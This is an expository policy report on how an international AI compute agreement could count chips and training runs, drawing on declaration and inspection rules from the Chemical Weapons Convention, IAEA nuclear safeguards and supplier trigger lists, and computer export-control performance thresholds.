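Suppose a company based in one state has ten H100s in each of three others. If chips are counted by owner, the company has 30 and must declare them. Each host state can inspect the ten chips on its territory but may not know about the rest. The company's home state can order it to disclose its worldwide holdings but cannot send inspectors abroad to count them.

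The central technical body in MIRI's draft could do the sum. Each state gives it a register of the clusters within its jurisdiction, and the body coordinates any international transfer with both the sending and the receiving state. But the register includes only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so the three sets of ten would not appear in it and the body would have nothing to add up. Whoever applies an aggregation rule needs reports on pieces too small to matter separately. Seferis and Fist recognise this by setting their limit for individual jobs at a hundredth of the legal threshold.

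Each state could keep a national list of owners with, say, at least four H100-equivalents, and send an international body only the entries for foreign owners and for domestic owners with chips abroad. The body would then add up those entries by owner. This would be a modest amount of data, but governments would still have to keep records on chips that the main text of MIRI's draft leaves unregulated.

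Training runs raise the opposite problem. Under the draft, a state must report large runs by any entity within its jurisdiction. If a Japanese company trains a model in a data centre in Norway, both governments could plausibly consider the run theirs to report. The central body would count the run twice if both reported it, and miss it if each left it to the other. The parties could prevent this by giving every run an identification number. The developer's home state would report the model's total, and each host state would report the computing performed on its territory under the same number. The central body would then check whether the host states' figures add up to that total.

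The home state should also be responsible for a total that exceeds the limit, because it can order the developer to stop. Host states would be responsible for the accuracy of their own parts. If the home state has not joined the agreement, the agreement would need to require host states to obtain the full total from the developer before letting it use their machines.

Seferis and Fist think sharing reports is technically easy and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Governments will also worry about who sees the results. Under MIRI's draft, the central body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so a third country that reported its companies' work would be informing the two leading AI powers.

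Customer codes would hide some of this, but every country would have to use the same code for the same company. If Norway recorded a developer as customer 17 and Canada recorded it as customer 402, nobody could match the entries. Somebody would have to keep the list that links codes to companies, and the parties would have to decide whether to trust the central body with it.

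## How the Chemical Weapons Convention grades what must be declared

Chemical companies have filed graded declarations since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but its members could not simply ban the ingredients, because many also go into plastics, ink and medicine. The 193 member states therefore report certain chemicals and factories every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects some of the sites. What a state must report about a site depends on which chemicals the site handles and how much of each.

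### The three schedules

The treaty lists chemicals in three groups, called schedules. Their criteria weigh how dangerous a chemical is against how widely industry uses it for peaceful purposes. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives examples of each:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals that armies have used as weapons, or easily could, and that have very few peaceful uses. Nerve agents and the poison ricin are on it. Some of these chemicals do have small legitimate uses, such as treating cancer or calibrating tests for shellfish poisoning.
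- Schedule 2 contains precursors (ingredients for making weapons) and a few toxic chemicals that also have commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas and an ingredient of water-based inks.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that could serve as weapons or precursors but that industry uses widely. Phosgene is a poison gas and a raw material for polycarbonate plastics. Triethanolamine is a precursor of one kind of mustard gas and an ingredient of shampoo.

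A chemical's place on the lists therefore doesn't show how poisonous it is. Armies have used both phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons, but both are in Schedule 3 because so many factories need them.

### Plants that make unlisted chemicals

States must also declare many factories that make nothing on the schedules. This fourth category covers plants that produce "discrete organic chemicals", a term that includes nearly all carbon compounds with a definite chemical identity but excludes polymers, carbon dioxide and a few other substances. The treaty covers these plants because the owner of a pesticide or drug factory, for example, could use its reactors, pipes and skilled staff to make poison.

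The treaty sets a lower declaration threshold for plants that make organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The nerve agent sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that already handles these elements would need less conversion to make such weapons. Inspectors check that the site's activities match its declaration and, in particular, that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there.

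The treaty exempts sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, the compounds of carbon and hydrogen found in oil and gas. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, revised in 2022, a site loses the exemption if it makes any other organic chemical, and its hydrocarbons then count toward the total. For example, a plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of benzene has nothing to declare, but if it also makes one tonne of an alcohol, it must declare all 5,001 tonnes.

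### The thresholds

The table shows the annual quantities above which a state must declare a site and above which the OPCW may routinely inspect it. The Schedule 2 figures come from the treaty's Verification Annex, as reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The figures for unlisted chemicals come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3 comes from the treaty text in acts.co.za's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* gives the Schedule 1 quantities and the Schedule 3 inspection threshold.

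| Category | Declare above | Inspect above | Activities that count | Years that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research, medicine or drugs; no minimum for work on protection against weapons | Every declared facility | Production | Past and coming year |
| Schedule 2, the starred chemical BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | Production, processing, consumption | Past three years and coming year |
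| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Same | Same |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Same | Same |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Production | Past and coming year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total | Production | Past year |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Production | Past year |

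The Convention limits quantities only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may produce no more than one tonne of these chemicals combined in a year, and hold no more than one tonne combined at any time. Companies may make any amount of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for permitted purposes.

The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and about seven times for Schedule 3. For most unlisted chemicals the two thresholds are the same, so nearly every declared plant that makes them is open to inspection. The large gap in Schedule 2 gives the OPCW a record of many sites that it has no right to inspect routinely.

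The activities that count also differ by category. A factory that buys 10,000 tonnes of phosgene and turns it all into plastic does not have to declare a Schedule 3 site, because it produced no phosgene. A factory that buys two tonnes of thiodiglycol to make ink must declare a Schedule 2 site. The Schedule 2 test covers activity in the previous three years, so that site must still be declared for some time after the factory stops using the chemical.

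More dangerous categories also require more detail. A Schedule 2 declaration gives the amount of each chemical that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, each plant's capacity and the purpose of the work. States must also declare planned activity 60 days before the year begins, and report any added activity five days before it starts. For a site that makes unlisted chemicals, a state reports the owner, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and a broad production range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, but does not forecast activity.

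The inspections differ too. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, which can last up to 96 hours, and inspectors can see the records they need to check that nobody has diverted the chemical. At a plant that makes unlisted chemicals, the OPCW gives 120 hours' notice. Inspectors can stay for at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to more, and they can see records only if the host state agrees that this would help.

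### Adding up within a site and a country

The treaty defines a plant site as one or more plants in the same locality under one operational control, together with shared facilities such as offices, laboratories and warehouses. This combines the site rule and the ownership rule discussed earlier for AI chips. Two unrelated companies on neighbouring plots have two sites, and one company with factories in two towns also has two.

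The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) show how to add up production within a site. Both examples concern a Schedule 2 chemical with a 100 kg threshold:

- Three plants expect to make 20, 25 and 15 kg. The site total is 60 kg, so the company declares nothing.
- Three plants expect to make 50, 30 and 45 kg. The site total is 125 kg, so the company declares all three plants, although none of them would reach 100 kg alone.

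The treaty itself is less clear. It covers sites with "one or more plant(s) which produced" more than the threshold, which a government could read as requiring at least one plant to exceed the threshold alone. On that reading, the second site would declare nothing. The British reading makes it harder to avoid a declaration by dividing production among buildings.

For Schedules 2 and 3, a site totals each chemical separately. A site that makes 60 kg each of two chemicals with 100 kg thresholds is below the threshold for both. For unlisted chemicals, the site adds them all together and compares the total with a 200-tonne threshold.

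That total can depend on whether a company does the work in one plant or two. If one plant makes an intermediate chemical and converts it into another product, only the final product counts. If a second plant on the same site does the conversion, both count. Suppose a company makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate and converts it into 110 tonnes of a drug ingredient. If it does both steps in one plant, the total is 110 tonnes and it has nothing to declare, but if it uses two plants, the total is 230 tonnes and it must declare the site.

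States also report national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. In 2002 they agreed to apply the site thresholds to most of these totals, so small amounts at different sites can add up to a reportable total. If ten companies each import 15 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg threshold, no company has to declare a site, but the state must report 150 kg of imports.

A government can only calculate its national total if it knows about the small amounts. The treaty lets each state decide how to collect the data. Britain makes companies report any quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical that they produce, process, consume, import or export, and then sends the OPCW the national total.

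### Mixtures and a twelve-year negotiation

Many products contain a small amount of a scheduled chemical, and requiring states to report all of them would create too much paperwork for the OPCW. The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 chemical but gives no percentage. It requires a declaration for these mixtures only if the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it would create a risk, and it leaves the details to later guidelines.

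In May 2000 the member states exempted mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor. They took much longer over the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2. The November 2008 edition of the handbook's industry section, OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008), still listed the guidelines as under consideration. States finally agreed on them in December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect:

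- A mixture with 1 percent or less of the toxic chemical is exempt.
- A mixture with between 1 and 10 percent is exempt if the site handles less of the chemical in a year than the inspection threshold.
- Above 10 percent, the ordinary declaration threshold applies.

A site that processes 10 tonnes of a mixture containing 5 percent of a chemical with a 100 kg declaration threshold handles 500 kg of that chemical. This is five times the declaration threshold, but the site is exempt because the amount is below the inspection threshold of one tonne. If it processed 25 tonnes of the mixture, it would handle 1,250 kg of the chemical and have to declare. Britain has a stricter, flat concentration limit of 1 percent, so a British site would have to declare in both cases.

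The 30 percent rule is easy to apply but ignores total weight. A factory that processes 1,000 tonnes of a 30 percent thiodiglycol solution need not declare it, even though the solution contains 300 tonnes of a mustard gas precursor, thirty times the inspection threshold. A factory that processes four tonnes of a 31 percent solution must declare the 1.24 tonnes it contains. The 2009 rule partly avoids this problem by including a weight limit.

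British guidance applies the percentage limits to the highest concentration reached at any point in the operation, so a company cannot avoid declaring a nearly pure chemical by diluting it before sale. The treaty has no exemption for low concentrations of unlisted organic chemicals.

### The schedules do not define chemical weapons

The schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and which sites the OPCW can routinely inspect, but not what is illegal. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student diplomats, explains that under Article II of the treaty, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon if somebody intends it as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A state cannot rely on a claimed peaceful purpose if the types and quantities of its chemicals do not fit that purpose.

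Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, and water companies use it as a disinfectant. It contains no carbon, so a chlorine factory is also outside the fourth category and has nothing to declare. But a shell filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon. The nerve agents that states added to Schedule 1 in 2019 were likewise already illegal as weapons.

Whether the treaty permits tear gas depends on how it is used. Police may use it against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared that they possessed riot control agents, mostly tear gases. That year, the OPCW tested a grenade and soil samples that Ukraine had collected from a trench near the front line, and found CS, a common tear gas.

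Keeping the lists separate from the ban lets them be short and precise. Their drafters didn't have to predict every poison somebody might invent, because the ban covers unlisted poisons too. But inspectors who find an unlisted poison need evidence of what its owner meant to do with it, since they can't establish a violation by measuring the quantity.

### How the OPCW spreads its inspections

Member states had declared 5,502 industrial sites by the end of 2024, according to OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on that year. The table compares these sites with the 200 industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024. The last column gives the average number of inspector working days per visit.

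| Category | Declared sites | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share of open sites inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 |

Governments have long disagreed about this distribution of inspections. Some developing countries want inspections to be based on how dangerous the chemicals are, and object that plants with no scheduled chemicals receive most of the visits. Western governments have tended to want more visits to these plants, because there are so many of them and some could switch to making weapons.

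Both sides can cite these figures. Plants for unlisted chemicals received 69 percent of the visits but only 51 percent of the inspectors' time, because those visits are short. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would need about 32 years to visit each of these plants once. If every plant were equally likely to be chosen, a plant misused for ten years would have about a 27 percent chance of a routine inspection in that time.

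The treaty also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, the limit is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 20 sites can therefore receive up to four inspections, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive up to 20, or one for every 50. This protects large industrial countries from constant inspections, but a plant in a small country can face a much higher chance of inspection than a similar plant in a large one. According to the UN disarmament office, UNODA, the OPCW had carried out 500 industry inspections in China by the end of 2024, an average of about 18 a year since the treaty took effect.

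Total inspections have also fallen. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the member states, objected that the budget allowed for only 210 in 2026 and urged a return to 241 in 2027. India had already argued at the OPCW's Executive Council that the organisation could afford 241 without a larger budget. Even 241 inspections a year would reach fewer than 5 percent of the sites open to inspection.

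### What the inspections and declarations turned up

None of the 200 inspections in 2024 recorded an "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for a question about compliance that inspectors could not settle. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three inspections took place at sites that appeared to be subject to inspection only because of errors in their declarations.

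These results suggest that declared sites are mostly what their owners report, although inspectors took samples for analysis on only six visits. They provide little evidence about sites that states leave out. The OPCW has spent years trying to establish what was missing from Syria's declarations and has a special team for the task. The treaty also lets a state request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, declared or not, but no state requested one in 2024.

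Declarations are less reliable than the inspection results suggest. Only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities in 2024 met the deadline. The OPCW compares exporters' and importers' reports of trade in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. In 2023, these reports did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold (70 percent).

Most of the causes the handbook lists for these mismatches are mundane. A cargo may leave one country in December and reach another in January, so the two governments report it in different years. Some governments apply different limits for mixtures, and others confuse units of weight or lack the legal power to collect data from traders. In 2008 the member states agreed on common definitions of "import" and "export" to reduce the mismatches, but made them voluntary.

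## How nuclear safeguards and trigger lists define what must be reported

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals and sets a quantity for each. Nuclear agreements instead cover all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in a state's peaceful activities, except what specific provisions exclude. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states do not turn this material into weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges member states without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards.

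A safeguards agreement requires a state to account for nuclear material on its own territory, while a trigger list names the material and equipment that exporting countries should sell only to buyers under safeguards. A state that built a reactor entirely from its own parts would still have to account for the fuel, even though it bought nothing on a trigger list. The list would also restrict a country's exports of reactor vessels if that country owned no uranium and so had almost nothing to account for.

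### Where full accounting starts

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the standard text for safeguards agreements. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, so a state can't avoid safeguards by keeping its plutonium abroad.

The accounting begins when uranium pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched leaves the plant that produced it, so mines and ore-processing plants are outside it. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the 0.7 percent found in nature. Before the accounting begins, a state has to report only its imports and its exports to states without nuclear weapons, unless the material is for a non-nuclear use.

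A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine. It must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of this material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

On request, the IAEA exempts small quantities. The limits apply to the whole state, so spreading material over many laboratories gains nothing. A state can exempt one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, and the formula gives less weight to uranium that is further from weapons grade:

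- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
- Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts at its weight times its enrichment.
- Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts at its weight times five times the square of its enrichment.

For uranium at 5 percent, the multiplier is 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, so a state could exempt 80 kg if it exempted nothing else. The two uranium formulas give the same answer at exactly 20 percent, so a state gains nothing by enriching to just below that level.

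The IAEA uses a similar unit, the effective kilogram, to decide how closely to watch a site. It puts different nuclear materials on a common scale, roughly as the H100-equivalent does for chips. Plutonium again counts at full weight, and uranium at 1 percent enrichment or more counts at its weight times the square of its enrichment. A site that holds or handles no more than five effective kilograms a year gets at most one routine inspection a year.

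The same unit sets the threshold for advance notice of exports. A state must notify the IAEA before it sends more than one effective kilogram to another state, and it must add up smaller shipments to the same state over three months. For example, three 400-gram shipments of plutonium within three months require notice if they all go to one country, but not if each goes to a different country.

### The significant quantity

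The best-known number in safeguards is the significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It allows for material lost during manufacture and differs from the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, points out that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though writers often call it that.

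The significant quantity sets how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect. It isn't a declaration threshold either, so a state with 2 kg of plutonium has to account for it, even though this is a quarter of a significant quantity. How fast inspectors need to detect a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

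The table converts the three measures into weights of actual material. The exemptions in the first three rows share the one-kilogram limit.

| Material | Most a state can exempt | One effective kilogram | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.1 kg | 1.2 kg | 28 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 80 kg | 400 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
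| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

A state can exempt far less than a significant quantity of plutonium, but a full significant quantity of natural uranium. The uranium exemption is tolerable because the state would still have to enrich the material, which takes a plant that is hard to build.

From 1974, the IAEA also offered a "small quantities protocol" to states that kept their nuclear material below the exemption limits and had none in a nuclear facility. The protocol suspended most safeguards procedures, including the requirements to file an initial report and admit inspectors, so the IAEA largely had to take these states' word that they still qualified. In 2005 its Board of Governors recognised this as a weakness, and the revised protocol requires an initial report and allows inspections. A compute agreement that excused countries with few chips from filing any register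 would have the same weakness.

### The material balance

The IAEA divides nuclear sites into areas where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. At intervals, the operator stops and measures what is there. The accounts then give:

**material unaccounted for = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory**

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The ending inventory is the amount the operator actually finds. Take a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel:

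- Beginning inventory: 120 kg
- Increases during the year: 900 kg
- Decreases during the year: 870 kg
- Book inventory: 120 + 900 − 870 = 150 kg
- Ending inventory: 144 kg
- Material unaccounted for: 150 − 144 = 6 kg

Some plutonium normally goes unaccounted for at a plant like this, because it sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. The IAEA's benchmark for uncertainty in plutonium reprocessing is a standard deviation of 1 percent. For the 900 kg that entered the plant, that is 9 kg, so the missing 6 kg could easily be measurement error.

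An error of 9 kg is larger than the significant quantity of 8 kg. Suppose inspectors investigate only when the discrepancy exceeds two standard deviations, or 18 kg. If someone stole 8 kg and the errors followed a normal distribution, the discrepancy would exceed 18 kg only about 13 percent of the time. Inspectors at a larger plant would be even less likely to detect the theft, because the expected error in kilograms grows with the amount of material the plant handles while the significant quantity stays the same. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, and at some plants it asks for accounts much more often than once a year.

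Reactors are easier to account for because their fuel arrives and leaves in whole assemblies that inspectors can count. The balance should therefore be exactly zero, and any other result needs investigating. AI chips can be counted in the same way.

### Trigger lists and equipment made for nuclear work

The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. The same condition covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing material such as plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty doesn't define that phrase. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), 15 supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. They called the result a trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers the requirement for safeguards.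 The list has no legal force of its own, and the committee's 39 members apply it through their national export laws.

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Its trigger list is similar to the Zangger Committee's, but its conditions are stricter. The Zangger Committee asks for safeguards on the exported item and on the material that the buyer produces or uses with it. Under the *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2023), a buyer without nuclear weapons must normally have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including material unrelated to the sale. This gives a state that wants to import a reactor a practical reason to declare its other peaceful nuclear material.

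"Especially designed or prepared" is a purpose test, like the one in MIRI's draft for chips "designed primarily" for AI. It works better for nuclear equipment because the purpose often leaves physical evidence. The IAEA's version of the list, in the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (IAEA, 1997), has several examples:

- Zirconium tubes count if they are for a reactor and contain less than one part hafnium to 500 parts zirconium. Hafnium absorbs neutrons, so reactor builders pay to remove it. Most other customers have no need to.
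- Tanks for plutonium solutions may be very narrow, with a diameter of at most 175 millimetres for a cylinder. The shape prevents an accidental chain reaction, which is not a concern in an ordinary chemical works.
- Graphite counts above a stated purity and density if the exporter ships more than 30 tonnes to one country within 12 months for use in reactors. The exporting government decides whether the graphite is for a reactor.

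The list also excludes reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, unless someone could reasonably modify them to make significantly more. This exception resembles the phrase "could be configured" in MIRI's draft, and an exporter has to make a similar judgement about what a buyer might do later. But few companies sell reactors, and a government can examine each sale individually, which it could not do for every server.

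Both groups also had to deal with exporters splitting up controlled items. The suppliers' guidelines warn exporters not to defeat the controls by sending an item as component parts.

### Items with ordinary uses

Many machines that could help to build a bomb also have ordinary uses. A machine tool that can cut centrifuge parts, for example, can also cut aircraft parts. Such tools fail the purpose test, so a buyer could import them and use them to make the items on the trigger list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list for these dual-use items in 1992. Its history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), gives the reason that a member of the NPT had done this for a secret weapons programme. The history does not name the country, but the date and description fit Iraq.

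The two lists need different drafting. The trigger list gives examples of a general category, so an exporter facing an unfamiliar item can ask whether it was designed for nuclear work. The dual-use list is definitive and describes each item narrowly, in technical detail, because a vague entry would restrict much ordinary trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists only items it considers both "significant" and "controllable", and says it has continued to revise the entries, most recently in July 2025.

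A dual-use item can go to an ordinary factory if the exporting government is satisfied about how the buyer will use it. When one member refuses a sale, it notifies the others, and they consult it before approving a similar one. Since 2004, the guidelines have also called for members to have legal powers to control unlisted items that may be intended for a weapons programme. Companies can routinely check their products against the precise list, and governments can use this "catch-all" rule to control sales of other items to suspicious buyers.

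### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and had a full safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad that the IAEA visited regularly.

Iraq's agreement already covered this uranium because it applied to all nuclear material, declared or not, but routine inspections checked much less. Under the IAEA's standard text, inspectors on a routine visit may go only to agreed points within a site and examine the operator's records. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if a state's information seems inadequate, but it needs some reason to suspect a problem and must consult the state about access.

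The material balance could not reveal the programme either. Uranium that a state never declares does not enter the beginning inventory or the increases, so the declared accounts can balance while a second stock exists elsewhere. According to an IAEA booklet, safeguards had concentrated on declared material. Inspectors checked whether declarations were correct but had few means of finding out whether they were complete.

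States also did not have to report some of the evidence that could have helped. A state had no general obligation to tell the IAEA about a workshop making enrichment equipment if there was no uranium in it. It had to send preliminary design information for a new nuclear plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the IAEA's Board changed that deadline to the point when the state decides to build the plant.

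### How the Additional Protocol widened declarations

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme of reforms that led to the model Additional Protocol four years later. A state that adopts the protocol must declare many things that contain no nuclear material:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, wherever it takes place;
- 15 kinds of manufacturing and construction, including centrifuge rotor tubes, reactor control rods and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control;
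- every building on a nuclear site, with a map and a description of its use;
- uranium mines, with their location and production capacity;
- exports of listed nuclear equipment;
- plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

States update most of this information once a year and report equipment exports every quarter. Goodman and Stern (2023) explain in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that the manufacturing and export reports help the IAEA judge whether a state's other declarations are consistent and complete. If a country imports equipment for a reprocessing plant but declares no such plant, the IAEA can ask why. It can also ask the importing state to confirm what the exporter reported. The equipment lists, which began as conditions on sales, thus became part of the declaration system.

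The protocol sets a weaker reporting duty for private research. A state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report enrichment and reprocessing research that it does not fund or control. This may be enough where governments run most of the sensitive work. But private companies do most frontier AI development, so a similar clause in a compute agreement would apply the weaker duty to most of that development.

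The protocol also covers small stocks of uranium that aren't yet subject to full accounting. A state must describe each location with more than 10 tonnes. It must also report the combined total for smaller locations with more than one tonne each, if that total exceeds 10 tonnes. For example, a state must report a national total of 13.2 tonnes if it has twelve warehouses with 1.1 tonnes each, but it doesn't have to report twelve warehouses with 0.9 tonnes each, even though they hold 10.8 tonnes altogether. A rule for AI chips could use the same two steps, so that an international body would learn the total in small clusters without receiving the address of each one.

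The IAEA does not check all this information systematically. It may visit selected places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples of dust or soil that can reveal undeclared nuclear work. On a site that inspectors are already visiting, notice can be as short as two hours.

A state with a safeguards agreement can refuse the protocol. The suppliers' guidelines put some pressure on states to accept it by making the protocol, or for now a regional accounting arrangement, a condition for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology. Countries that make AI chips could put a similar condition on sales, although a state that can produce its own chips would lose less by refusing.

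### How far the comparison with computing goes

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends partly on the designer's skill, and 8 kg is only a planning figure. But there is a physical minimum, because too little material in a given arrangement cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Better centrifuges make enriched uranium cheaper but don't reduce how much a bomb needs. The IAEA has therefore been able to keep the same significant quantities for decades.

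No comparable minimum is known for the computation behind a dangerous AI model. At the threefold annual improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years, less than half their draft's reporting threshold. A treaty could copy the accounting rules from nuclear safeguards, but its thresholds would probably not last as long.

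Material balance accounting also works better for chips than for training. Inspectors can detect that a chip is missing by comparing a physical count with the records, but a finished training run leaves no stock of used operations for them to measure.

AI chips are also more like dual-use machine tools than centrifuges, since the same chip can train a harmless translation model or one that a treaty forbids. The dual-use list is therefore a closer precedent than the trigger list for a list of declarable chips.

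The NPT also exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) from its safeguards requirement. Each has volunteered some civilian material or sites, from which the IAEA chooses what to inspect. An AI agreement that let the United States and China choose which clusters to declare would miss much of the hardware it was meant to cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it requires declarations from both countries under the same rules as every other member.

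## How export controls on computers set and kept raising their thresholds

The IAEA has kept the same significant quantities for decades, but the speed above which an American company needed a licence to export a computer rose almost a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits the US government for Congress. These export limits are the closest historical case of a performance threshold on computing, and official records show who raised them and why.

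### What the Wassenaar Arrangement does

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War body through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Wassenaar started work in 1996. Its members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most of the EU, but not China.

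Members agree on the lists by consensus. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, points out that the lists are politically but not legally binding. Each state applies them through its own export laws, so a Japanese company that wants to sell a listed computer abroad asks the Japanese government for a licence.

The lists cover exports, so a member doesn't have to declare to the others how many supercomputers it owns. They don't apply to a machine that stays in the country that built it.

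Wassenaar members exchange some information on their sales of dual-use goods to non-members, which is the closest the arrangement comes to requiring a declaration. This reporting can have its own threshold. In 2002 the United States raised the threshold for reporting certain licence-free computer sales from 6,500 to 75,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002). Such reports give, at best, a partial list of what non-members have bought.

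### From Composite Theoretical Performance to Adjusted Peak Performance

MTOPS was the unit of the first metric, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). It rated each processor by its fastest operations and adjusted for the length of the numbers:

**adjustment = 1/3 + bit length ÷ 96**

The composite theoretical performance (CTP) formula counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 16-bit operation as half. A processor that could do either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations per clock tick would score twice as high on the 16-bit operations, and the formula used the higher score. Cheap desktop chips gained many of these short operations for handling sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP therefore overstated their power for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

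CTP then added up the performance of a machine's processors, discounting all except the fastest. If the processors shared memory, each extra one counted at 75 percent, so eight processors of 4,000 MTOPS each would give 4,000 + 7 × 0.75 × 4,000 = 25,000 MTOPS. If data channels connected them instead, the discount also depended on the speed of the channels and the number of processors.

From 1999, experts proposed several replacements. Some wanted simply to count processors, and others wanted to include the speed of memory or of the links between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that these ideas either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a simpler metric, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the United States adopted the following April:

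**APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + ... + Wₙ × Rₙ**

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, which builders of specialised supercomputers used, apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

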